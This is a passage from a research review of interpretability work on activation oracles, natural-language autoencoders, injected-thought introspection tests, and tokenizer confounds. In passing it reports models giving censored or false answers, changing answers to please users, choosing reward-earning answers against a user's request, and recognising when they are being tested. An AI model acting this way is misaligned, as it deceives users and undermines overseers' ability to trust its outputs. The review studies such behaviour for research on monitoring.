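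These researchers also ran an oracle without activations. Qwen3 has learned about the 1989 killings at Tiananmen Square, the persecution of Falun Gong and the detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, but it often refuses to discuss them or gives false answers. The oracle seemed to extract this censored information from Qwen3's activations. But questions such as "is the model hiding information about organ harvesting?" already contain much of the answer, and the oracle, a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, has learned the same facts. It revealed censored information more readily without activations than with them. On most prompts, an ordinary copy of Qwen given the conversation as text did about as well as the oracle.

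This directly demonstrates question priming, although only on three topics. The researchers suspect that training the oracle to answer questions partly undid Qwen's censorship. If so, the experiment revealed something about the oracle's training but little about what the target represented.

The experiments so far remove or change different things:

| Test | What stays | What the researchers remove or change |
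|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | Question, text, model's knowledge | Activations |
| Answers from reconstructed text | Question, model's knowledge, recovered text | Anything else in the activations |
| Oracle without activations | Question, oracle's knowledge | Text and activations |
| Same phrase in two versions of a problem | Question, oracle's knowledge, nearby words | Earlier context |
| Same prompt with different secret words | Question, oracle's knowledge, all of the text | Target's fine-tuning |

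Some of the group's results were more encouraging. When they steered Qwen slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected a change while the text still looked almost normal. The oracle also picked the correct reason for a change of direction in Qwen's reasoning from four options in about 10 of 15 cases, compared with 7 for a language model given only the same few words of text. With only 15 questions, that difference is too small to mean much.

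### Better training and a shared set of tests

Bauer and colleagues tried to reduce the vagueness and hallucination by changing how they trained the oracle. They partly blame LatentQA's questions for both problems. Those questions ask for details of long instructions that an activation may not contain, so training on them rewards guessing. For the new dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning into two parts and wrote a question about the second. The answer had to be hard to infer from the text of the first part but plausibly present in the model's activations on that text.

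They also trained on text that the target had written, gave the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, and doubled the strength of the injected activations. To measure the effect, they built AObench, a collection of tests that includes the secret words, the missing information and the problems with hidden numbers. Its overall score is adjusted so that 0 means chance. The original recipe scored 0.244, replacing LatentQA's questions raised this to 0.310, and all the changes together raised it to 0.435. A separate score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. The researchers nevertheless call the gains in capability marginal and say the oracles still hallucinate frequently.

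One AObench test gives the oracle activations from identical words in different contexts and checks whether its answers differ meaningfully. Bauer and colleagues report a significant improvement on this test. This is probably the most relevant result for text inversion. However, activations can also carry words from earlier in the text, so a changed answer could still come from recovered text.

They also argue that the earlier tests underestimated the oracles. On yes-or-no questions, oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" regardless of the activations, but the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No" can still carry information. On a test of whether the target had changed its answer to please the user, the original oracle's accuracy was 50%, no better than chance, but its AUC was 0.83. AUC measures how often the oracle gives a higher probability of "Yes" to a random true case than to a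 random false one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The gap between the two scores is a good reason to use AUC, but it doesn't fully explain the earlier results, because the March group also reported an AUC of only 0.60 for this kind of test. They used just 20 prompts, so the difference may be partly due to chance or to the choice of examples.

On questions about why a model was about to change its mind, the original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The second score beat a text-only baseline that had the full context. But early in the project, Bauer and colleagues also trained a model on the same tasks with all of the preceding text and no activations, and it performed about as well as an oracle. They say they are too uncertain about this result to present it as strong evidence. The model was also a copy of the target, so it could have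 computed similar activations while reading the text. If the result held up, oracles would be less useful for monitoring a model whose text is available, but still useful for finding where a model stores information or for examining a fine-tuned model whose secrets an ordinary copy doesn't share.

### Descriptions without a question

A verbalizer doesn't have to answer a specific question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a target model at Anthropic to work together. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ with a fixed instruction to describe it and writes a description $z$. The other copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training reduces the average squared error, which the researchers report as the fraction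 of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}.$$

Here AR is the reconstructor and $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The instruction is the same for every activation, so its wording can't explain why the descriptions differ. This mattered when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Korean or another language. The descriptions referred to that language well before the model switched to it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers then found the likely cause, which was training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. If they had asked an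 oracle "Does the model think the user is Russian?", a "yes" would have been weaker evidence, because the question's wording could have influenced the answer.

The other alternative explanations remain. Text inversion is part of the training, because the verbalizer first learns to reproduce summaries of the text up to the chosen token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five tests they used to track the autoencoders' progress.

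The verbalizer also fills in details from its own knowledge. On a passage about Korean historical records, it named the Joseon Wangjo Sillok, a real set of royal annals that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme of a text were more often true than claims about details, and true claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The reconstructor discourages false details only weakly. Deleting true claims from a description generally harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors.

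Even when the prompt contains no question, people can still read the description with one in mind. In a study of whether Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested, the researchers generated descriptions at 50 tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any description mentioned a test. Even rare false mentions could add up over 50 descriptions, as they did over Patchscopes's 32 attempts. As a baseline, only two of 50 coding transcripts from normal use met the criterion, and both were about designing evaluations.

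Editing the descriptions gave better evidence that they can reflect something the model uses. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's description, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and adding a random vector had less effect. Because the edit changed only the word for the consequence, it probably did more than make a particular answer more likely.

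### Descriptions of mental arithmetic

Researchers outside Anthropic tested whether published autoencoders for three open models could reveal how a model solves a problem without writing any steps. They used about 900 problems from school math competitions, told the models to answer immediately, and verbalized the activation just before the answer. Gemma 3 27B solved 15% of the problems and Llama 3.3 70B solved 18%.

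Some descriptions look like reasoning. For the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), the description of Gemma's activation included the formula, the fraction 14/7 and the answer, 2. Such cases were rare, and most descriptions also contained irrelevant numbers and methods. Of Gemma's 763 wrong answers, only two had a description that explained the mistake reasonably clearly.

A coherent description may not show how the model reached its answer. The verbalizer might recover the rough problem and the answer from the activation and then make up the steps, since it can do simple arithmetic itself. A description with real intermediate steps should allow a better reconstruction than one with invented steps, but the researchers found no such advantage. The autoencoder for Qwen2.5 7B, the smallest of the three models, had a larger error on these problems than a well-chosen constant vector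 would have, and changing a key number in the problem made almost no difference to its reconstruction.

One of the two clear mistakes shows how persuasive an invented explanation could be. The problem asked for the smallest positive whole number $n$ for which $2^n + 1$ and $2^n - 1$ are both composite, meaning not prime. The answer is 6, which gives 65 and 63, but Gemma answered 561. The description referred to a search for the smallest composite "pseudoprime" and to Carmichael numbers, which pass a common test for primes without being prime. The smallest Carmichael number is 561, so the description seems to explain the error exactly. When the researchers edited the description to state the right problem and steered the model with the difference, Gemma answered correctly.

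However, Gemma also mentioned Carmichael numbers in three of ten attempts when the researchers gave it only the problem and the answer 561 and asked it to make up a description. The successful correction is weak evidence too. The researchers made similar edits for 65 wrong answers that seemed likely to be correctable. Steering with the edit for the same problem fixed 11 of them, and steering with the edit for a different, randomly chosen problem fixed 10.

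## Asking a model to name an injected thought

In concept injection, the researcher adds a vector for a concept such as "bread" to a model's activations while it runs, then asks the same model whether it notices an injected thought and what the thought is about. The researcher therefore knows the right answer, which is usually not the case when a verbalizer describes activations. But the vector that the model is supposed to notice also makes it more likely to write "bread".

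### The original experiment

At Anthropic, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried this on nine released Claude models. The study first appeared online in October 2025. To make a vector for a word $w$, Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about $w$" and saved the activation at the last token before the reply. Subtracting the average activation for a set $X$ of other words left what was specific to $w$. Lindsey then added a multiple of this vector to the residual stream at the same layer:

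$$v_w = h_\ell(w) - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} h_\ell(x), \qquad h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\,v_w.$$

The number $\alpha$ is the injection strength. If the activation for "bread" were $(5, 2)$ and the average for the other words $(1, 2)$, the vector would be $(4, 0)$. Injecting it at strength 2 would turn an activation of $(0, 3)$ into $(8, 3)$.

The prompt stated that a researcher would inject "thoughts" into the model on half the trials. It ended with the question "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" The injection began just before this question and continued while the model wrote its reply.

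Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the reply was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The order matters because a model that had already written "bread" could notice the odd word in its own text. In one failed trial, where the vector for "ocean" was injected, a model denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". With 50 random words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the released models never claimed to detect an injected thought.

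Lindsey also tested two simpler explanations. One was that injection turns any "no" into a "yes", but the same vectors did not produce more "yes" answers to unrelated questions. The other was that the vector makes the model more likely to mention the injected concept, and claiming to detect a thought is an easy way to do so. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt so that a model that detected nothing would talk about a concept of its choice. Opus 4.1 still claimed to detect a thought in 18% of 50 trials.

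Some Claude models also named the concept when Lindsey asked "What are you thinking about?" Lindsey considers this less impressive, since a tendency to say the word would be enough to produce this answer.

### Detection and identification in two open models

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They injected each of 821 concepts, including Lindsey's 50, at many layers and strengths, running 61,575 trials on Qwen and 26,272 on Llama. They scored detection (whether the model claimed to notice an injected thought) separately from identification (whether it also named the right concept). The rates below average over injection strengths and exclude incoherent replies.

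| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, best layer | 53.9% (layer 30) | 31.7% (layer 30) |
| Detection, worst layer | 3.6% (layer 80) | 4.3% (layer 70) |
| Identification, best layer | 13.9% (layer 70) | 12.9% (layer 30) |
| Identification, worst layer | 1.3% (layer 80) | 0.7% (layer 80) |
| Detection without injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

The last row is based on few trials. If the true false-positive rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no false positives in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. This chance stays above 5% for any $p$ up to about 9.5% when $n = 30$, or 5.8% when $n = 50$. False positives could therefore explain the detection rates at the worst layers, but the rates at the best layers are far too high to be explained this way.

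In both models, the best identification rate was much lower than the best detection rate. In Qwen, the two rates also peaked at very different layers.

### Two explanations for a correct name

Suppose the model replies that it detects a thought about bread. It may have detected that its activations contained something about bread and reported this. Or it may have detected only that something was unusual, begun an answer that had to name a thought, and written "bread" because the injected vector had made that word likely. Lederman and Mahowald call the second kind of mechanism content-agnostic.

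A simple model shows what the content-agnostic account predicts. Let $p_0$ be the probability that the model would name the injected concept without the vector, and let the vector add $b$ to the score of that word. The probability becomes

$$p = \frac{p_0\,e^{b}}{1 - p_0 + p_0\,e^{b}}.$$

As an invented example, suppose that without an injection, a model completes "The thought is about" with "apple" 60% of the time and "bread" 0.1% of the time. A boost of 4 raises "bread" to only about 5% and leaves "apple" at 57%. A boost of 7 raises "bread" to 52% and lowers "apple" to 29%. The model would often name the right concept under strong steering and give its default answer otherwise, without detecting what the concept was.

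### Apples

Lederman and Mahowald counted 4,733 responses in which Qwen reported detecting a thought but named the wrong concept. In 3,542 of these (74.8%), the wrong guess was "apple". It was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. "Apple" was not among the 821 injected concepts, and it makes up only 0.003% of the words in a large collection of film subtitles. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant words than the injected concepts.

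Lederman and Mahowald argue that if the detection mechanism had access to the concept, wrong guesses should be related to it, as "butter" is to "bread". Their scoring weakens this argument. They told the language model grading the replies to accept anything "in the same semantic neighborhood" as correct and to mark only clearly unrelated words as wrong. A near miss such as "weather" for "lightning" therefore counted as correct, so the wrong guesses were bound to look unrelated. However, the scoring doesn't explain why so many of the wrong guesses were the same word.

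One possibility is that the question itself brings up "apple". To test this, the researchers asked both models for words without injecting anything, and measured the probability that the reply would begin with "apple":

| Prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Name a word. | 96.9% | 0.01% |
| Say a word, any word. | 68.0% | under 0.01% |
| Name a noun, any noun. | 35.2% | under 0.01% |
| Say a word. | 21.3% | 0.01% |
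| Pick a random word. | 2.4% | under 0.01% |
| Name the first word that comes to mind. | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| What word are you thinking of? | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Without an injection, Qwen clearly defaults to "apple" on some wordings of the prompt, but not on the full injection prompt. There, the logit lens gave "apple" a probability of at most 0.014% at every layer, so the question alone does not explain the guess. It explains even less in Llama, where "apple" was rare on almost every prompt but still became the most common wrong guess.

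However, a reply to the injection prompt naturally starts with "I", "Yes" or "No", so a low probability of "apple" as the first word is unsurprising. For a closer baseline, a researcher could make the unsteered model begin with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about", record the next word, and subtract the baseline probability of "apple" from the steered result. Lindsey reports some evidence of this kind. A version of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals sometimes claimed to detect a thought when there was none. Its most common answers were "apple" and "elephant", so "apple" may simply be an easy way to finish the sentence once a model has said "yes".

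Measuring only the first token can also be misleading. When asked to name a fruit, Llama gave "apple" a probability of 1.6% and the token `P` a probability of 86%. `P` could begin "Pineapple", "Pomegranate" or several other names, so the measurement doesn't show which fruit Llama names by default.

### Putting the word in the transcript

In the original prompt, the model's reply to the explanation is a fixed "Ok." Lederman and Mahowald replaced it with the concept word, so that the model appeared to have said "Bread." for no reason just before the question. When they made this change without injecting anything, neither model claimed to detect a thought, despite the obvious oddity in the transcript.

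When a thought was injected, the word in the transcript improved identification more than detection at every layer. In Qwen, detection rose most at layer 75, from 22.7% to 34.1% (11.4 percentage points), and identification rose most at layer 35, from 6.1% to 23.8% (17.7 points). In Llama, both rose most at layer 40, detection by 7.8 points and identification by 9.3.

The researchers conclude that the models detect an anomaly internally and then work out its content by other means. The experiment does show that priming can improve identification more than it improves detection. But in the primed version anyone could name the concept by reading the transcript, so the extra correct answers are little evidence of how the model finds the name when the transcript doesn't contain it.

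### Ending the injection before the reply

A more direct test is to stop adding the vector before the model begins to write. When Lederman and Mahowald did this with Qwen, detection hardly changed, but the share of replies that mentioned the concept fell significantly for injections at layers 50 to 90. This suggests that most of the correct names at those layers had depended on continued steering.

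At layers 20 to 40, which include the layers where detection was highest, stopping the injection made no significant difference to how often the concept appeared. Continued injection therefore can't explain why the model named the concept at these layers, although some steering may remain because the model can still attend to activations from the part of the prompt that received the vector.

The timing of the names fits the content-agnostic account better. In another experiment on Qwen, "apple" and other wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply, while correct names appeared after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 words for injections at layer 35. The claim of detection often came with the first token. If the model could identify the thought as bread from the start, there would be no obvious reason for "bread" to appear later than "apple". A delay makes sense if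 the vector has to overcome a default answer.

### Questions that should get "no"

If naming the injected thought is doubtful evidence of introspection, the case for introspection depends mainly on whether the model can detect the injection. "Yes" has no obvious connection to the meaning of "bread", but steering a model with "bread" might still make it more likely to say "yes".

Lederman and Mahowald first repeated Lindsey's check with 20 unrelated questions, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole, and found little general tendency to answer "yes". However, injection made the models noticeably less consistent on two questions that they had answered "no" without it. In 11.2% of trials, Llama said that snakes have eyelids, and in 22.7%, Qwen said that it had a special interest in fruits.

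Questions that copied the format of the injection prompt had a larger effect. In one, the researcher offered to give the model, on half of the trials, the sensation of having hands, then asked whether it had hands it could feel. Qwen answered "yes" 29% of the time at layer 30 and strength 6. In another, the researcher asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Qwen always answered "no" without an injection, but with one at the same layer and strength, it answered "yes" in 16.3% of coherent trials. The detection rate for real injections was higher, at roughly 30% to 60%, but this prompt format evidently makes a steered model more likely to say "yes".

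The question about hands may measure more than a bias towards "yes". The prompt tells the model that the researcher may have changed something inside it, and the researcher has. A model that detected the change but couldn't tell what it was could reasonably attribute it to the hands. This explanation works less well for the cow.

The researchers also showed Qwen and Llama a transcript of the experiment with a fictional model and asked whether that model had received an injected thought. They were still steering the model that answered, but it had no information about the fictional one. At many layers, it said "yes" about as often as when asked about itself.

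### What Lederman and Mahowald revised

In some early layers, Qwen reported a thought in itself much more often than in the other model. In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this gap as evidence of "direct access", meaning that the model was reading its own state rather than inferring an injection from the unusual situation.

They later noticed that the third-person prompt was also much longer, because it contained a whole transcript. When they wrote equally long prompts about an injection into Qwen itself, detection in the early layers was low too. The gap they had attributed to the prompt's content therefore seemed to be caused by its length.

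They then wrote a short third-person prompt that asked Qwen to detect thoughts in a second model called "Chat". Qwen now reported thoughts in the other model far more often than with the long prompt, but in many cases still significantly less often than in itself. The remaining gap supports their original interpretation, but they say they are less confident in it because the results depend so much on the wording. They still think the models detect anomalies through a real internal mechanism.

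Even when a steered model answered that it detected nothing, the logit lens often showed a ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers that was 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. On unrelated questions, injection mostly lowered this ratio. The models' answers may therefore understate how often they detect an injection.

### How an injected vector leads to "yes"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 3 27B detects injected thoughts, using 500 concepts. They find it unsurprising that a model can name an injected concept, because a "bread" direction in a late layer can simply cause the model to write "bread". To study naming on its own, they started the model's reply with a claim to detect a thought and measured how often it then named the right concept. The model did so more often when they injected the concept's vector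 in later layers, whereas detection was highest for injections in the middle layers.

They then tested whether one direction could account for detection. Suppose a vector $v$ leads to "yes" whenever it points far enough along a fixed direction $d$, so that $v \cdot d$ exceeds some positive threshold. For two concepts $A$ and $B$,

$$(v_A - v_B)\cdot d = -\,(v_B - v_A)\cdot d,$$

so at most one of the two differences could lead to "yes". The researchers injected both differences for 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts, and in 23.3% of pairs both led to detection. A single "yes" direction can't produce this result. One direction did matter, though. When they replaced a detectable concept's component along it with that of an undetected concept, detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%.

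The mechanism the researchers found works mostly by suppressing features that promote a negative answer. These features, which they call gates, are in the later layers and are active by default. An injection activates many weaker features in the layers just after it. These weaker features vary by concept and suppress the gates. When the researchers injected a concept but reset the top gates to their values without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The rate of correct naming after a forced "yes" fell much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%. Naming therefore relies largely on other parts of the network, as Lederman and Mahowald's account would predict.

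Refusal training seems to reduce detection. Removing a direction associated with refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. Before chat training, the model did not detect injections, since it claimed to notice a thought about 40% of the time whether or not one had been injected.

These results make a simple bias towards "yes" an unlikely explanation for Gemma's detections. But a circuit that responds to many kinds of disturbance, usually without needing to identify the concept that caused them, closely resembles a content-agnostic mechanism.

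### Unusual activations or an unusual prompt?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, asked what models are detecting when they detect an injection. In the usual design, every trial with an injection is unusual and every control trial is normal, so a model that notices anything odd will score well. The researchers added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept with the words "You are obsessed with X. Everything you want to say somehow relates to X." These trials changed the activations only through the text.

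Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported an injected thought when the prompt had been manipulated instead. When the researchers added manipulation of the prompt as a third answer, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The researchers conclude that the models may only be sensitive to irregularity in general. They don't claim to have shown that models lack introspection. Confusing the two kinds of manipulation would be an understandable error, since an obsessive prompt also changes a model's activations.

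Another way to keep the concept's meaning from supplying the answer is to ask where the injection was. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, gave models ten labelled tokens, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked for the label. There is no reason to expect a vector that raises the probability of "bread" to make "6" more likely than "7". Averaged over six sets of labels, three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters gave the right position 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. With random vectors of the same size, the models scored below chance. They also scored low when the concept word was in the text and nothing was injected.

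The researchers kept the 300 concepts that worked best in a preliminary test, so these scores are higher than a random set of concepts would give. The smaller Llama model also had a strong bias towards naming a position. With shuffled digits as labels, it correctly answered "none" on only 13% of trials without an injection. But that bias wouldn't help a model pick the right position out of ten, so the models must have used some information about the injection, though not necessarily about its concept.

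### Asking after the injection is over

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept vector into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first message and a fixed reply. They removed the vector before asking whether the model detected an injected thought, then measured the probability of "yes" after "The answer is". The text was identical with and without the injection, so any difference in that probability had to come from what remained in the model's stored activations.

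At first, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document that explained how a transformer can access its earlier activations and included the abstract of Lindsey's study. With this document, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. Accurate information in the prompt made the model far more sensitive to injections and increased false positives by only 0.6 percentage points.

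The false-positive rate was 0.8%, so the document arguing that models can introspect did not by itself make this model answer "yes". In Llama 3.3 70B, the same document raised the false-positive rate to 97%, and accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9%. Accuracy is the average of the correct-answer rates on trials with and without an injection, so chance is 50%.

Whether the information was correct may not have mattered much, either. When the prompt wrongly said that the researchers had retrained the model's weights, the document helped the Qwen model even more, raising its accuracy to 84%, compared with 70% for the correct description. Accuracy also reached 84% when the prompt only asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and meaningless Latin filler replaced the document. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that mentioning changes to a model's internals may trigger a trained denial,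 which the document helps overcome.

Their test of identification is the strongest evidence against a wholly content-agnostic account. They gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts, in a different order each time, and asked for the number of the injected one. A tendency to say "love" would not by itself produce the digit next to "love". They measured how much the answer $G$ revealed about the injected concept $C$ with mutual information:

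$$I(C;G) = \sum_{c,g} P(c,g)\,\log_2 \frac{P(c,g)}{P(c)\,P(g)}.$$

The mutual information between the injected concept and the model's answer is 0 bits if the model gives the same mix of answers regardless of the concept, and $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits if it is always right. The document raised the mutual information from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, and the best of the 24 prompts reached 1.66 bits. These answers were read from a late layer with the logit lens because the signal was weaker in the model's final output.

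Default answers were common here too. With the document, the model gave the right number 99.7% of the time when "programming" was injected, but it also chose "programming" in 43% of all cases. "Truth" accounted for another 32%, so two of the nine concepts received three quarters of the answers. Dividing the rate of correct answers for a concept by how often the model chose it overall adjusts for these defaults. The ratio is 2.3 for "programming", 8.1 for "love" and 1.0 for "bread", which the model chose no more often when it was injected than it did overall. Averaged over the nine concepts, the model was right about 30% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

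Lederman and Mahowald reply that such results show only that the effects of steering persist, not that the model recognises them as an injected thought. If the stored activations still contain something about love, the model could match them to "love" in the list, much as it would if the earlier text had been about love. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. Detection and identification improved together across prompts in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, but not significantly in the two larger models they tested. Even in the smaller model, detection was at chance with the prompt that gave the best identification.

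## Tests for both confounds, with worked numbers

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues could adjust for Qwen's tendency to answer "programming" because they knew how often it gave that answer when they had injected something else. Tests for tokenizer artifacts and question priming make the same kind of comparison. The researcher removes or changes one possible cause, keeps everything else fixed, and checks whether the result changes.

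### Matching the items

The easiest precaution against a tokenizer artifact is to choose items that the tokenizer treats alike. For example, a comparison of medical words with other words should use groups with a similar mix of token counts and frequencies, and avoid pieces such as `itis` that are common in only one group. If the pattern still appears, those differences did not cause it.

Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, measured how much one unmatched property, token length, can raise a classifier's accuracy. They trained classifiers to tell from a token's input embedding whether the token contains a given letter. Long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, so a classifier can do fairly well by detecting length. When they matched the lengths of the positive and negative examples, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 84.0% for GPT-J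 and from 79.4% to 75.5% for GPT-2. Guessing would score 50%, so length accounted for 4 of GPT-J's 38 percentage points above guessing, or about a tenth.

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied which parts of a model copy single tokens and which copy whole words, partly by having models translate lists of words. They scored only the first token of each answer, so they dropped every pair of words that began with the same token. Otherwise, plain copying would have counted as translation. They also repeated the experiment on single-token words. The contrast between the two kinds of copying was weaker but remained, which suggests that part of it had depended on word length in tokens.

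Matching controls only for the properties a researcher thinks of, and it can leave an unrepresentative set of words. Most specialised medical terms take several tokens, so a set matched to everyday words would contain "nurse" and "blood" but few names of diseases. A negative result on that set might not hold for the excluded terms. When meaning and tokens are too closely correlated for matching, crossed items like Haslett's Chinese characters are a better choice.

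### Predicting the result from the tokens alone

Another test is to train a simple classifier on the tokens alone, given either as a list of which tokens are present or as their input embeddings. If it predicts the property as well as a probe on layer 20 does, the probe's score isn't evidence that the model computed anything by layer 20.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the test to a well-known claim that language models contain a map of the world. The researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from activations in Pythia-160m, a small open model. Probes on the input embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. When they passed the same embeddings through layers with random weights, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer. Probes on the trained model's later layers did clearly better than probes on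 the random layers, so the model had added some spatial information, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

A strong score from embeddings shows that the classifier didn't need the later layers. It doesn't show that the pattern is only about spelling, because the language model's training also shapes the embeddings, and the one for "London" may well encode that London is in England. A list of token identities is a stricter baseline because it contains no learned meaning, although a classifier can still memorize which tokens go with which label. Memorization can't raise the test score if the test items share no tokens with the training items.

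Embeddings can also contain patterns that come only from the tokenizer. Sato and Sasano trained a small model on text with every letter replaced at random, so there was no language to learn. Their letter classifier scored 50.0% when each scrambled word was a single token and 58.2% with byte-pair encoding. If a tokenizer merges `b` and `c` early, a token ending in "b" will rarely come before one starting with "c" in the same word, so the model can learn something about a token's letters from its neighbours. Accuracy was 62.4% with a tokenizer built to test this explanation, and it fell to 50.1% when the researchers replaced each token with a random one of the same length.

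### Cutting the same string differently

A researcher can also give the model other tokens that spell the same text, as Busigin and Pinter did when they split "advanced" into `_ad` and `vanced`. A pattern that depends on one particular token should then disappear.

Models sometimes treat two segmentations of the same word as different words. *Say Anything but This* (Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee, 2026) asked open models to replace marked words in news articles, in over 11,000 trials. The models sometimes returned the same word in different tokens, such as `un`, `bel` and `ievable` instead of the single token `unbelievable`. Ayoobi and colleagues conclude that the models took the new tokens for a new word. But they sampled with considerable randomness, which can produce unusual tokens by itself. They also marked the words with brackets, and some tokens may have changed only because removing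 a bracket puts a space directly before the word.

More often, models handle unusual segmentations well, which limits what we can conclude from a pattern that survives them. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split multiple-choice questions into single characters. Using much the same method as Kaplan and colleagues, they checked whether each original token was among the five closest matches to the activation at any character. In Gemma-2-9B, about 96% of the original tokens appeared among these matches in the best layer, so the model had largely rebuilt the words.

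To test whether the model used the rebuilt words, the researchers subtracted each word's direction from the activations at its letters. Accuracy dropped substantially when the subtraction began in the early layers and hardly changed when it began in the late ones. So a "market" direction that still responds to the letters m, a, r, k, e and t does not need the token `market` as input. But it may still detect the rebuilt word "market" rather than economics, and only a paraphrase without the word can separate those explanations.

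If the pattern disappears, the result is also ambiguous, because the new segmentation may have impaired the model's processing of the text in general. The table shows how much accuracy the models lost on four sets of questions, along with the highest share of original tokens found in any layer.

| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Original tokens found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.5–7.8 | 96–97% |
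| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.3–9.1 | 51–55% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.8–35.8 | 56–71% |

If a pattern vanished in Llama after this treatment, we could conclude little about tokens, because the model could no longer answer many of the questions. Larger models in the same family lost less. On the easiest set, Qwen2.5 lost 24.5 points with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.3 points with 7 billion. Size doesn't reliably predict the loss across families, though, since the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model lost 58.4 points and ended up near chance. The share of tokens found doesn't reliably predict it either, since that share was higher in Llama than in Qwen. Yang and colleagues think recovery in the early layers matters most, but they could not explain the differences between families.

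In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), randomly splitting text into valid tokens lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 11.6 points, while splitting it into characters lowered the score by 24.0. Splitting only the word under study should lower it less than either method did.

The researcher also needs to measure how much splitting text into characters impairs the model's reading in general. Suppose the split lowers the score on a "medical" direction from 8 to 3. If scores on the directions for sport and law fall by a similar proportion, the model is probably reading all of the text badly. If they stay near their usual levels, the medical score probably depended on particular tokens. Yang and colleagues made a similar check on one of their interventions. When they stopped the letters of "France" from exchanging information, the probability of "Paris" as its capital fell from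 99.98% to 18%, but the other likely answers were mostly capitals too, such as Rome and Berlin. The intervention had disrupted the model's information about the country while leaving intact its information that the answer should be a capital.

### Another tokenizer, or bytes

Changing how a trained model's input is split into tokens gives it input it was not trained on. Repeating the experiment on a model trained with another tokenizer avoids this problem. Most pairs of models also differ in many other ways, but *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) provides fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers. Each has about a billion parameters, and all were trained with the same architecture, data sources and number of steps. Tokens that two models share also have the same starting embeddings. The vocabularies range from 259 entries, for a tokenizer that works on bytes,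 to more than 256,000.

A pattern that appears in all fourteen models is unlikely to come from one tokenizer's splits. If it appears in only some of them, a researcher can check whether it follows the way their tokenizers cut the relevant words. This check is necessary because the models also differ in ability. In *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026), the model with BERT's tokenizer scored 36% on one English test, while most of the others scored between 75% and 82%. A pattern might be missing from that model because it learned less.

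The models were also trained on different amounts of text. Each received about 100 billion tokens, roughly 100 gigabytes for the byte-level model and 471 gigabytes for the one with Gemma 2's tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues kept the token count equal because equal amounts of text would have required different amounts of training. They also point out that real tokenizers differ in vocabulary size, algorithm and treatment of spaces all at once, so a difference between two models can't be attributed to any one of these.

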